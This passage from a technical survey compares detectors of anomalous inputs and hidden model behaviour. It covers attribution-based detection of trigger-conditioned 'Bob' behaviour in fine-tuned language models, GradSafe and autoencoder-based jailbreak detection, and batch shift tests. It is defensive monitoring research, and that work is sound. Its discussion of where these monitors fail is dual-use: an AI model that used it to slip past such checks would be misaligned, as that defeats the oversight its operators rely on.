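Yes-or-no questions make the choice of output fairly easy. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used them to compare attributions with activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the question mentions a character called Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. The detector must flag the Bob prompts after seeing only Alice prompts.

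In an earlier version of these datasets, a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each role. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-type names, and the test set contained the hardest quarter with the other twelve names of each type. So even the normal test prompts had new names and harder questions, which a good detector should ignore. Adding names made detection with activations harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one.

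For the attributions, $F$ was the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. For each attention head $h$ with activation $a_h$, Johnston and colleagues estimated how $F$ would change if the head's average activation $\bar{a}_h$ replaced its actual one:

$$\phi_h(x) \approx (\bar{a}_h - a_h) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_h}$$

This is gradient times activation with the opposite sign and with the average as the baseline instead of zero. It gives 32 numbers per layer in both models, compared with 4,096 for the main stream of activations.

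They scored both kinds of profile by Mahalanobis distance and by the *local outlier factor*, which compares how densely the trusted examples surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. The table gives AUROC for the local outlier factor, with scores combined across all layers. These are *online* results, meaning that the detectors were given only the trusted set before the test.

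| Task | Mistral, attributions | Mistral, activations | Llama, attributions | Llama, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.900 | 0.993 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 0.885 | 0.999 | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.966 | not given | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| Language inference | 0.957 | 0.513 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
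| City's hemisphere | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.537 | 0.583 |
| City's population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.479 | 0.581 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.619 | 0.410 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.659 | 0.488 |

On language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, attributions separated the two characters well on Mistral, while activations were close to chance. The scoring rule doesn't explain the difference, because Mahalanobis distance on the attributions also reached 0.908. On Llama, attributions reached only about 0.55, or 0.57 at the best single layer. But Llama had not learned to treat the two characters differently on this task, so there was little for a detector to find. The same is true for hemispheres and science questions. Population and sentiment are clearer failures of the detector, because Llama did learn the difference on those tasks.

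Averaged over the tasks, attributions did about as well as activations, with far fewer numbers per layer. On Mistral, attributions average 0.837 and activations 0.846 on the nine tasks that both averages share. Including squaring, which the average for activations leaves out, raises the average for attributions to 0.850. On Llama, attributions average 0.730 and activations 0.762, but without the three tasks that Llama failed to learn, the averages are 0.83 and 0.84.

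Activation and attribution detectors also succeed and fail on different tasks and layers. The AUROCs of two activation detectors with different scoring rules had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, while those of an activation detector and an attribution detector had a correlation of 0.60. In several cases, attributions did modestly better than chance while activations did no better than chance. The reverse was much less common. This suggests that combining the two could work better than using either alone, but simply joining the two vectors brought no improvement.

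### Whether the detector finds the faulty reasoning

A detector can have a high AUROC here without detecting Bob's faulty rule. On modular addition, Mistral's answers barely depended on the character's name, yet a detector using activations identified the Bob prompts with an AUROC of 0.999. It was presumably reacting to a difference between the names that had little effect on the answer. Attributions should not reflect such a difference. Their AUROC was lower, at 0.885, but still much too high for a task with almost no abnormal behaviour to detect.

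The attribution detector's AUROC on Mistral was almost the same when the characters Alice and Bob gave different answers (0.840) as when they agreed (0.844). Johnston and colleagues had hoped attributions would be informative when the answers differed, because some change inside the model should then switch one answer to the other. One possible explanation is that the model uses Bob's rule even when it gives the right answer, which mechanistic anomaly detection should catch. Another is that the detector is reacting to the kind of name, which it can detect equally well in both cases. Testing Bob-type names on a model that answers every character correctly would help distinguish these explanations.

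The science questions show another problem with the choice of output. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the test questions. A head that supports the correct answer raises the "Yes" logit relative to "No" on the first set and lowers it on the second, so its attribution changes sign and a normal test question can look abnormal. Attributing the chosen answer's logit minus the other answer's would avoid this reversal. But activations also did poorly on this task, so the sign change can't be the only problem.

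Johnston and colleagues also tested *offline* detectors, which have access to the unlabeled test prompts before scoring them. All the offline results they report use activations. The best method looks for directions in which the test prompts vary more than the trusted ones, and gives extra weight to distance in the direction with the most excess variation. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On the sentiment task with Mistral it reached 0.975, far above any online detector. Bob prompts were not rare in the test data, which makes the extra variation easy to find. Even with this advantage, the method scored 0.814 on language inference with Mistral, below the 0.957 for online detection with attributions.

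### Comparing a prompt's gradients with those of harmful prompts

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) works around the missing class score by supplying a fixed reply. It pairs each prompt with the word "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. This gradient shows how the weights would have to change to make "Sure" a more likely reply. Xie and colleagues expect these changes to be similar across harmful prompts, because agreeing to any such prompt goes against the model's safety training.

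The method works as follows:

1. Take two harmful and two harmless reference prompts, pair each with "Sure", and compute the gradients.
2. Cut each gradient matrix into rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.
3. For each slice, average the gradients of the two harmful prompts to get a reference, and measure each prompt's cosine similarity to it.
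4. Keep the slices where the average similarity is at least 1 higher for the harmful prompts than for the harmless ones.
5. For a new prompt, average its similarity to the reference over the slices kept, and flag the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25.

Step 4 is strict and keeps about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a gap of more than 1 requires the harmless prompts to have a negative average similarity. With only two harmful prompts, a high similarity between them and their own average means little. Even if their gradients in a slice were equally long and at right angles to each other, each would have a similarity of 0.71 to the average. The selection therefore depends largely on the harmless prompts.

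GradSafe computes the gradient of the loss on a chosen reply with respect to the model's weights. It then compares this gradient with those of known harmful prompts using cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude. Most other detectors in this field flag departures from normal instead. A strange but harmless prompt should therefore pass GradSafe unless its gradient happens to point in a similar direction to those of the harmful prompts.

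Xie and colleagues tested the detector on ToxicChat, a collection of real user queries, and on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful. They report the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Detector | ToxicChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 |
| GradSafe without selecting slices | 0.633 | not given |

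GradSafe's lead over Llama Guard is impressive because GradSafe uses only four reference prompts, while Llama Guard is a version of the same Llama 2 model fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to recognise unsafe content. Without the selection of slices, GradSafe is no better than Llama Guard on ToxicChat. When asked whether a prompt was safe, Llama 2 caught 82% of the unsafe ToxicChat prompts, but only 24% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. GradSafe caught 67% of the unsafe prompts, and 75% of those it flagged were unsafe.

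The choice of reply made a large difference. On XSTest, "Sure" gave 0.936 and "I'm sorry" 0.914, but "I" gave only 0.687. Xie and colleagues think that an explicit agreement or refusal engages the weights that safety training shaped, while a neutral word does not. "I" can begin either kind of answer, so making it more likely need not change whether the model agrees. GradSafe also depends on the model having had safety training. It scored 0.574 on XSTest with a version of Llama 2 that had none, compared with about 0.44 for random guessing.

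### GradSafe as a baseline

GradSafe did much worse in the tests in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (December 2025). These tests used models that accept both images and text, and a balanced set of harmless inputs and jailbreaks from many sources.

| Model | AUROC | Jailbreaks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | AUROC of the best activation detector |
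|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 (7B) | 0.754 | 96.9% | 64.9% | 0.986 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 0.720 | 85.1% | 44.7% | 0.981 |

A detector that flags almost two thirds of harmless inputs is useless in practice. A better threshold could reduce the false alarms, but with an AUROC near 0.75, no threshold can catch nearly all harmful inputs and also pass nearly all harmless ones. GradSafe did better on an easier test, with an AUROC of 0.851 on LLaVA, but it scored only 0.680 there on FigStep, an attack that puts the harmful request into the image as text. Xie and colleagues' explanation would predict such a result if these models' safety training covered images less thoroughly than text.

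The best activation detector takes the activations at the prompt's last token from a middle layer, passes them through a small trained network, and measures whether the result is closer to known harmless data or to known jailbreaks. This adds about 5% to the time of a forward pass, while GradSafe also needs a backward pass. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the activation detector was trained on about 2,000 examples, including many jailbreaks. It also needs examples of new kinds of attack. Without any, it failed to detect jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, but five to ten examples greatly improved its performance.

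### Counting active latents

A sparse autoencoder gives a detector a different set of features. The activations in a language model are hard to interpret individually, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites the activation vector $x$ as a longer vector $z$ in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

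The entries of $z$ are the latents, and each column of $D$ is the direction in activation space that one latent represents. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few latents. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable concept. Some versions drop the second term and instead keep only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

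In *At the Edge of Understanding* (June 2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues use the number of active latents as a sign of OOD input. They reason that an autoencoder trained on familiar text will need more latents to describe unfamiliar text, or will describe it badly. This only works if the number can vary, so they avoid autoencoders that always keep the $k$ largest latents.

To be sure that typos were out-of-distribution (OOD), they trained a small language model from scratch on simple stories without any. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text was split into tokens. As they added typos, the number of different latents active in a story rose almost linearly, to nearly 30% above normal when every word had one. Llama 3.1 8B also activated more latents as they added typos to exam questions. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% with typos in 5%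 of the words, and fell further with more.

Their score for a single input combines the reconstruction error with a measure of surprise:

$$E_{\mathrm{SAE}}(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which latent $i$ is active. Suresh and colleagues call this an energy score, but it is unrelated to the energy computed from logits. A latent that is active on 1% of the training examples adds 4.6 to the score for each unit of activation. One that is active on half of them adds nothing, and one that is active on more than half lowers the score.

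For the small model, the average score was 528 on clean stories and 569 on the same stories with typos in half the words. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text, so the score can't reliably identify individual inputs with mild shifts. It might still add information to other detectors, because its correlations with entropy and Mahalanobis distance were both below 0.09 in absolute value.

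The results on jailbreaks warrant more caution. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 9,938 jailbreak prompts and compared the successful ones with those that Llama refused. They picked the 100 latents whose activity at the last prompt token correlated most with success. On average, 10.2 of these were active on successful jailbreaks and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones. A gap is unsurprising because the latents were chosen for correlating with success, though the total number of active latents was also higher on successful jailbreaks. The last token comes just before the reply, so some of these latents may reflect that the model is about to comply. The comparison included no harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how well the latents would detect jailbreaks in ordinary use.

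### Which latents are active

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (May 2026) introduced SAEgis, which detects adversarial images using a fixed list of suspicious latents instead of a total count. It is meant to protect vision-language models, which take images and text, from attacks that change an image so that the model describes something that isn't there. The paper tested it on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, with an autoencoder that has 32,768 latents and keeps 64 of them for each token.

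SAEgis first gives every latent a score on each image, based on its strongest activation and on how many image tokens activate it:

$$\mathrm{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x) \cdot \log\big(1 + n_i(x)\big)$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the activation of latent $i$ at token $t$, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens at which it is active. The method averages these scores over 100 attacked images and 800 clean ones, and keeps the 256 latents with the largest difference. For a new image, it counts how many of these latents are active at each token and averages over the tokens. The threshold is the value that only 2% of a separate set of clean images exceed. An ensemble version averages the counts from two vision layers and the layer that passes the image to the language model.

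One baseline detector compares ordinary activations with the averages for clean and attacked images. The other, PIP, trains a classifier on the model's attention when it answers an irrelevant question about the image. The table gives averages over three attacks and several datasets. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught.

| Detector | F1, same dataset | F1, different dataset | Precision, different dataset | Attacks caught, different dataset |
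|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, ensemble | 97.3% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary activations, ensemble | 98.0% | 82.2% | 71.4% | 99.9% |
| PIP | 95.0% | 79.4% | 96.8% | 70.4% |

Detectors using sparse latents did no better than those using ordinary activations when the training and test images came from the same dataset. They did better when one set contained everyday photographs and the other contained medical images. In that case, detectors using ordinary activations gave many false alarms, presumably because they couldn't distinguish a new type of image from an attack.

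SAEgis had the same problem to a lesser degree. When it was trained on medical images and tested on photographs, it caught every image altered by one attack, with a reported precision of 81.9%. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, this means that about 22% of clean photographs triggered an alarm, although the threshold was meant to allow 2%. Detection also depended on the layer used. After training on an older attack, the version that used only the layer leading into the language model caught 35% of the images altered by a newer attack on one photograph dataset, while the version that used the first vision layer caught 91%.

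In the same experiments, reconstruction error hardly differed between clean and attacked images, even though the attacked images activated unusual latents. This casts some doubt on reconstruction error as a warning sign. It doesn't directly contradict the results on typos, because the models, inputs and autoencoders were all different, but it suggests that the two parts of Suresh and colleagues' score can behave very differently.

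The third detector is SAID, which Karmacharya and colleagues published in July 2026. Its score is the cosine similarity between the input's latent vector $z_l$ at layer $l$ and the average latent vector $\mu_{\hat{c},l}$ for the predicted class $\hat{c}$, averaged over a set of layers $L$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\lVert z_l \rVert \, \lVert \mu_{\hat{c},l} \rVert}$$

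SAID flags inputs with a low score. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the total strength of the latents, only on their relative strengths. With ImageNet as the normal data, SAID's average AUROC on images from unfamiliar classes was 0.924 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other detectors and 0.708 for the logit-based energy score. For a ResNet-50, SAID was barely ahead of the best alternative, at 0.896 against 0.893. On SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble ImageNet's, SAID scored 0.643 with the ResNet, below the energy score's 0.721.

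Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID only on image classifiers. The missing class would again be a problem in a language model, because SAID needs an average profile for each possible prediction. One could store an average for each next token, but the same token can begin very different answers. Averages for each task or type of request might work better, but each new prompt would then need to be assigned to one.

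### From active latents to influential ones

SAEgis, SAID and the score from Suresh and colleagues all measure which latents are active and how strongly, but not whether the output depends on them. This may limit what the autoencoder adds. In the experiments with Alice and Bob, Johnston and colleagues tried counting latents that had never been active on the trusted set. Across tasks and layers, this detector's results had a correlation of 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance on ordinary activations. The autoencoders were trained on the models before fine-tuning, which may have made them less useful.

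Turning active latents into a sensitivity profile would take one more step. If the reconstruction stands in for the activations, the chain rule gives gradient times activation for each latent:

$$z_i \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} = z_i \, \big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x F\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's column of $D$. A latent whose direction is at right angles to the gradient contributes nothing, however active it is. One backward pass gives the contributions of all the latents in a layer, but only after someone has chosen $F$.

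Suresh and colleagues provide some evidence that the latents they study affect the output. They fine-tuned Llama so that successful jailbreaks would produce the average latents of unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on exam questions and no increase in refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful. The model's state at that layer therefore strongly influences whether it complies. But the training changed many latents together, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered or how much a particular reply depended on any of them.

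*Attribution graphs* extend the calculation to the links between latents. For one prompt, the graph estimates how much each active latent contributes to latents in later layers and to the output. A detector could record which links the model normally uses on trusted prompts and flag a prompt whose answer depends on unfamiliar ones, much as Qiu and colleagues did with effective paths in image classifiers. The detector's designer would still have to choose which output the graph explains. For a harmful request, the graph for the logit of "Sure" could look quite different from the graph for the refusal the model actually gives.

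## Detecting a shift across a batch of inputs

Suppose an attack or a new camera raises some measurement of every image by a fifth of its standard deviation. If the measurement is normally distributed, a detector that uses it on one image at a time has an AUROC of only 0.56. But the average over 400 images has a standard error of a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the same change moves the average by four standard errors, which almost never happens by chance. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Feature Shift Detection*, make the same argument about sensor networks, where an attacker can keep every reading within its usual range, but the distribution over a long run of readings may still differ from the usual one.

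### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test measures how different the old and new samples are, then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. One way is to pool the samples, split the pool at random many times, and measure the difference again for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the original one. A test that reports a shift whenever the p-value is below 0.05 raises a false alarm on about one unchanged batch in twenty, which is more than one a day for an operator who tests a batch every hour.

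Rabanser and colleagues compared several tests on images, including these three:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one feature at a time. It finds the cut-off at which the share of old values below it differs most from the share of new values below it, and uses that difference as its statistic.
- Maximum mean discrepancy handles all the features together. It compares how similar inputs are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples.
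- A domain classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones on half the data. If it beats guessing on the other half by more than chance allows, the distributions differ.

Running one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per feature raises the chance of a false alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten features and a significance level of 0.05, at least one feature needs a p-value below 0.005 to signal a shift. Although this rule is strict, they were surprised to find that separate tests did about as well as maximum mean discrepancy.

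### Testing the classifier's outputs

The choice of features mattered more. Rabanser and colleagues tried raw pixels, several kinds of compressed image, and the softmax outputs of a ResNet-18 trained on the old data. Testing each softmax output separately worked best overall. With 50 new images, it detected 47% of the simulated shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, compared with 26% for raw pixels. With 10,000 images, the gap was smaller (79% and 72%).

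One of the shifts was adversarial, with 10%, 50% or all of the new images altered by the fast gradient sign method. The table shows how often the test on softmax outputs reported a shift. The adversarial row averages over the three shares of altered images, and the two rows below it average over every type of shift.

| Condition | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 13% | 43% | 83% | 90% |
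| Any shift, affecting 10% of images | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Any shift, affecting all images | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| Some images of one class removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |

So even a test that uses only the outputs can detect an attack in a large batch, if the attacker has not tried to keep the outputs looking normal. Each adversarial figure comes from only 30 runs, and the attack is old and simple. Rabanser and colleagues did not test attributions, so their results give a baseline for sensitivity-based tests on images but don't show whether any such test can beat it.

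### Explanation shift

The main batch test that does use attributions works on tables of data, such as census records, where each feature is a column like age or education. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, a workshop paper, proposed comparing the attributions of old and new rows. A longer paper by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), also called *Explanation Shift*, turned the idea into a detector:

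1. Train a model on labelled data, and set aside some normal rows that it has not seen.
2. Compute the Shapley values of the model's prediction for each of those rows and for each new row. Every row becomes a sensitivity profile with one entry per column.
3. Mark the old profiles 0 and the new ones 1, and train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to tell them apart.
4. Measure the classifier's AUROC on profiles that it did not train on. A value near 0.5 means that the model uses its features in the same way on both sets.
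5. If the AUROC is clearly higher, read the classifier's coefficients to see which features' attributions changed.

The AUROC in step 4 measures how easily a single new row can be told from an old one. The strength of the evidence for a shift also depends on the number of rows. If nothing has changed, the AUROC still varies around 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.04 for 100 old and 100 new test rows and 0.013 for 1,000 of each. An AUROC of 0.58 is therefore borderline evidence of a shift in the smaller test and overwhelming evidence in the larger one.

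For a fixed model and reference sample, the attributions depend only on the input, so they can't shift unless the inputs do. Their advantage over the inputs is that they leave out changes that don't affect the model. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on three columns, the third unrelated to the target, and then added 1 to every value in the third column. A test on the inputs detected a shift, while tests on the predictions and the attributions did not.

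A shift can also change the distribution of attributions without changing the distribution of predictions. Suppose a model adds two numbers, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and the new data swaps the two ranges. The predictions have the same distribution, but the first number now contributes more and the second less. With a fixed reference sample, Shapley values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so any change in the distribution of predictions must also change the distribution of attributions.

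### The product of two inputs

The best-known demonstration uses two normally distributed inputs and a target equal to their product plus a little noise. The inputs are independent in the old data and have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, but each input's own distribution is the same in both. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 rows from each dataset and compared them with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60 for the two inputs but about $10^{-153}$ and $10^{-148}$ for their attributions.

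The Shapley values are easy to work out for a model that has learned the product exactly. Both inputs average zero, so if the model knows only one of them, its expected output is zero. The whole output appears when the second input arrives, whichever that is, and averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_1 x_2$$

For the inputs 2 and 1, the output is 2 and each input gets an attribution of 1. With a correlation of 0.2 between the inputs, their average product rises from 0 to 0.2, so the average attribution to each input rises from 0 to 0.1.

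This explains the tiny p-values, but it also means the example is weaker evidence than it seems. Each attribution is half the prediction, so a test on the predictions would have found the same shift. A joint test of the two inputs would have found it too, because with 50,000 rows, a correlation of 0.2 is about 45 standard errors from zero.

The case for attributions is somewhat stronger when the target also includes a third, independent input, as in $x_1 x_2 + x_3$. The prediction combines the shifted product with unrelated variation from $x_3$, while the attributions separate the two. The shift changes the average of the prediction and of the product by the same amount, but the prediction's standard deviation is about 1.4 times the product's, so the shift is harder to see in the prediction.

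### Results on real data

Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), compares explanation shift with other tests on the three-input example and on US income data. For the income data, he trained models on one ethnic group and then mixed in a growing share of people from another. The table shows how closely each test's score followed the size of the shift, where 1 means a perfectly linear relationship. Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of values would have to move to match another.

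| Test | Three-input example | Income, logistic regression | Income, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein distance on predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Ranking of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

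Explanation shift is the only test that does well in every column, though the Wasserstein distance comes close. On the income data, explanation shift was no better than a plain test on the inputs, and Mougan Navarro calls the difference statistically insignificant. The low score of the classifier on inputs in the three-input example may also be an artefact. If that classifier was a logistic regression, like the main detector, it could only detect changes in each input's average, and there were none. A classifier that could combine inputs might have found the correlation easily. The table also doesn't measure whether a test catches small shifts with few false alarms, and a score that rises in a straight line doesn't guarantee that it does.

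Other experiments used US census data, with models trained on Californians in 2014 and tested on each state in 2018. For income prediction, the shift was smallest in California and largest in Puerto Rico, where it came mainly from the attributions for place of birth. For predicting long commutes, the thesis reports the largest shift in Kansas, but the 2023 paper reports it in Puerto Rico. On the employment task, the AUROC was below 0.60 for most states.

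How much a new group changes feature attributions can depend on the model. On income data and on a survey of software developers, the same new group hardly changed the attributions of very shallow decision trees but clearly changed those of deeper ones. A test on the inputs alone could not have detected this difference, because its result is the same for every model.

None of this shows that the model's answers have got worse. The 2022 workshop paper presented explanation shift as a sign of declining accuracy, but according to the later work, it can't predict one. If shoppers with the same recorded characteristics start buying different things during a pandemic, the model can become wrong while its inputs, predictions and attributions all stay the same, and only new labels would reveal the error.

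Mougan Navarro also says that whether explanation shift can be used for images and text is an open question. The main experiments in the thesis used data with 20 to 25 columns, and the models were tree models, for which there are fast ways to compute Shapley values. For photographs, the profile would probably have to use neurons or latents instead of pixels, and it would take far more computation.

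### Finding the sensors that an attacker controls

An adversarial distribution shift may affect only a few features, and the operator needs to know which ones. Kulinski and colleagues consider a sensor network in which an attacker controls some of the sensors but can't see the others. The attacker can best avoid detection by replaying old readings. Each compromised sensor then keeps its usual distribution, but its readings no longer fit those of its neighbours. For example, one vibration sensor might replay readings from a quiet night while the one beside it picks up a running motor.

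The test therefore asks, for each sensor $j$, whether its distribution *given all the other sensors* has changed. Doing this separately for every sensor would be slow. Kulinski and colleagues instead fit one density model $p$ to the old readings and another, $q$, to the new ones, and use the gradients of their logarithms:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} \log p(x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} \log p(x_j \mid x_{-j})$$

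Here $x_{-j}$ stands for all the readings except $x_j$. The two sides are equal because the remaining factor, $p(x_{-j})$, doesn't depend on $x_j$. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every sensor. A sensor's score is the average squared difference between its gradients under the two models.

If two sensors have zero means, unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, the gradient for the first sensor is −5 at the readings (1, −1), which are very unlikely together. If the attacker replays old data, which removes the correlation, the gradient at the same point becomes −1. The second sensor's gradient changes by just as much, so with only two sensors the test can't identify which one is compromised. In a larger network, the compromised sensor loses its links to all its neighbours, while each neighbour may lose only one, so the method picks the sensor with the highest score.

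Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors, one of them possibly compromised. Detection success depended on the mutual information between that sensor and the others. If mutual information is calculated with natural logarithms, a value of 0.2 means that the others explain about a third of that sensor's variance on a Gaussian scale, and 0.01 means they explain only 2%.

| Mutual information | Precision | Share of attacks found and located |
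|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 13% |

Testing each sensor's distribution separately, as Rabanser and colleagues did with softmax outputs, detected essentially none of these attacks. The gradients here are sensitivities of a density model, not a classifier, so the gradient test detects broken relationships between sensors whether or not they affect any decision.

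Detecting attacks was much harder on real data. On household energy readings, gas sensor readings and daily COVID-19 deaths, natural drift made the basic test report an attack every time. Kulinski and colleagues then set the threshold using stretches of clean data in their original order, so that ordinary drift would not trigger an alarm. With this threshold, the test detected 9% of the attacks on the energy data, 2% on the gas data and none on the deaths data. When they shuffled the readings to remove the drift, it detected 96%, 100% and 83%, respectively. Without some model of how the data normally change over time, the test cannot reliably distinguish an attack from drift.

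### Ranking hidden features with a Bayesian network

Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, simulate shifts inside an image classifier. They compress each of three hidden layers to three features and divide each feature's range into five or ten intervals. A *Bayesian network*, a graph of conditional probabilities, then records how likely each interval is given the features in the previous layer.

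To rank the features, Alshareef and colleagues move one feature into a neighbouring interval for every training image and measure how much the Bayesian network's probabilities for those images change. A softmax over these changes gives each feature's importance weight. In an example with six features, the weights ranged only from about 0.14 to 0.19, so the ranking was not very decisive. The method also measures the Bayesian network's response, not the classifier's, and they acknowledge that it doesn't relate these features to the classifier's decisions.

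They also measured distances between the probabilities of 10,000 test images and those of attacked versions, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These distances revealed every type of attack except, in some settings, Carlini–Wagner. This is limited evidence that an operator could detect attacks, because an operator never has the originals of the attacked images. Distances such as the Euclidean one require them, since they compare the two lists of probabilities entry by entry, matching each attacked image with its original. They also did not compare two different clean batches, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate.

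### How a component would respond to new data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure how one part of a network would respond to a small change in the data distribution. They mix a small share $h$ of other data, such as legal text, into the training distribution $q$:

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

They then sample many slightly different versions of the trained weights, much as functional attribution does when it jitters them. The sampling favours weights that keep the loss low, so changing the data changes which weights it favours. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\phi_C$ be the rise in the average loss when only that component's weights vary. The *susceptibility* is the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ over the sampled weights changes as $h$ increases from zero:

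$$\chi_C = \frac{1}{n\beta} \left. \frac{\partial \langle \phi_C \rangle_h}{\partial h} \right|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\; L_{q'} - L_q\big]$$

Here $n\beta$ is the weight given to the loss in sampling, and $L_q$ and $L_{q'}$ are the losses on the original and the added data. The covariance on the right uses only network weights sampled with the original data, so each new mixture requires no retraining or further sampling.

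The same formula applies to a single token. If changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to make a token less likely, the head probably helps to predict that token, and the susceptibility for that token is negative relative to the average token. A positive value suggests that the head lowers the token's probability. In a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, patterns in these values separated the heads that continue repeated sequences from heads with other roles.

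Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to study a network's structure, and turning them into a detector would take further work. They chose the added data themselves, while a detector would receive a batch of unknown origin. One could treat the incoming batch as $q'$ and compute a susceptibility for every head. If the batch came from the training distribution, the two losses would be equal on average, so every susceptibility would be close to zero. One would still have to measure how much the values differ from zero on normal batches, set a threshold, and test it on abnormal batches.

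Two other difficulties are likely. First, computing the loss requires correct answers, which are available for ordinary text, where each next token is known, but not for a stream of unlabelled images. Second, in each layer of the small model, a single pattern across the heads accounted for at least 95% of the variation between tokens. A profile of susceptibilities might therefore vary mostly in size, with only a faint change in pattern to detect.

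### Rare attacks and harmless changes

Batch tests are weak against rare attacks. Suppose that an attack moves some measurement by two standard deviations but affects only a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs. The batch average moves by $2\varepsilon$, and for that to reach three standard errors, the batch needs about

$$n = \left( \frac{3}{2\varepsilon} \right)^2$$

inputs. That is 225 if the attack affects one input in ten, 22,500 if it affects one in a hundred, and 2.25 million if it affects one in a thousand. A detector for single inputs would find each attacked input equally easy or hard to catch in all three cases. Rabanser and colleagues likewise suggest outlier detection when only 10% of the inputs are abnormal. Susceptibilities have the same weakness, because a batch's susceptibility is the average of those of its tokens.

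Tests can also detect shifts that do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues' tests found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes slant slightly differently. They also found one between photographs of the same objects from different angles, a change that did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. Changes in features the model doesn't use don't affect explanation shift, but changes in the mix of inputs do. In the earlier example of a digit classifier that starts to receive mostly sevens, the attributions would shift even though the model classifies every image correctly. Comparing profiles within each predicted class should remove much of this effect.

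When a test indicates a shift, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. Someone has to supply correct labels, but unlike the tests that use no labels, this check can show whether the model is now making more mistakes.

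## How sensitivity-based and confidence-based detectors compare

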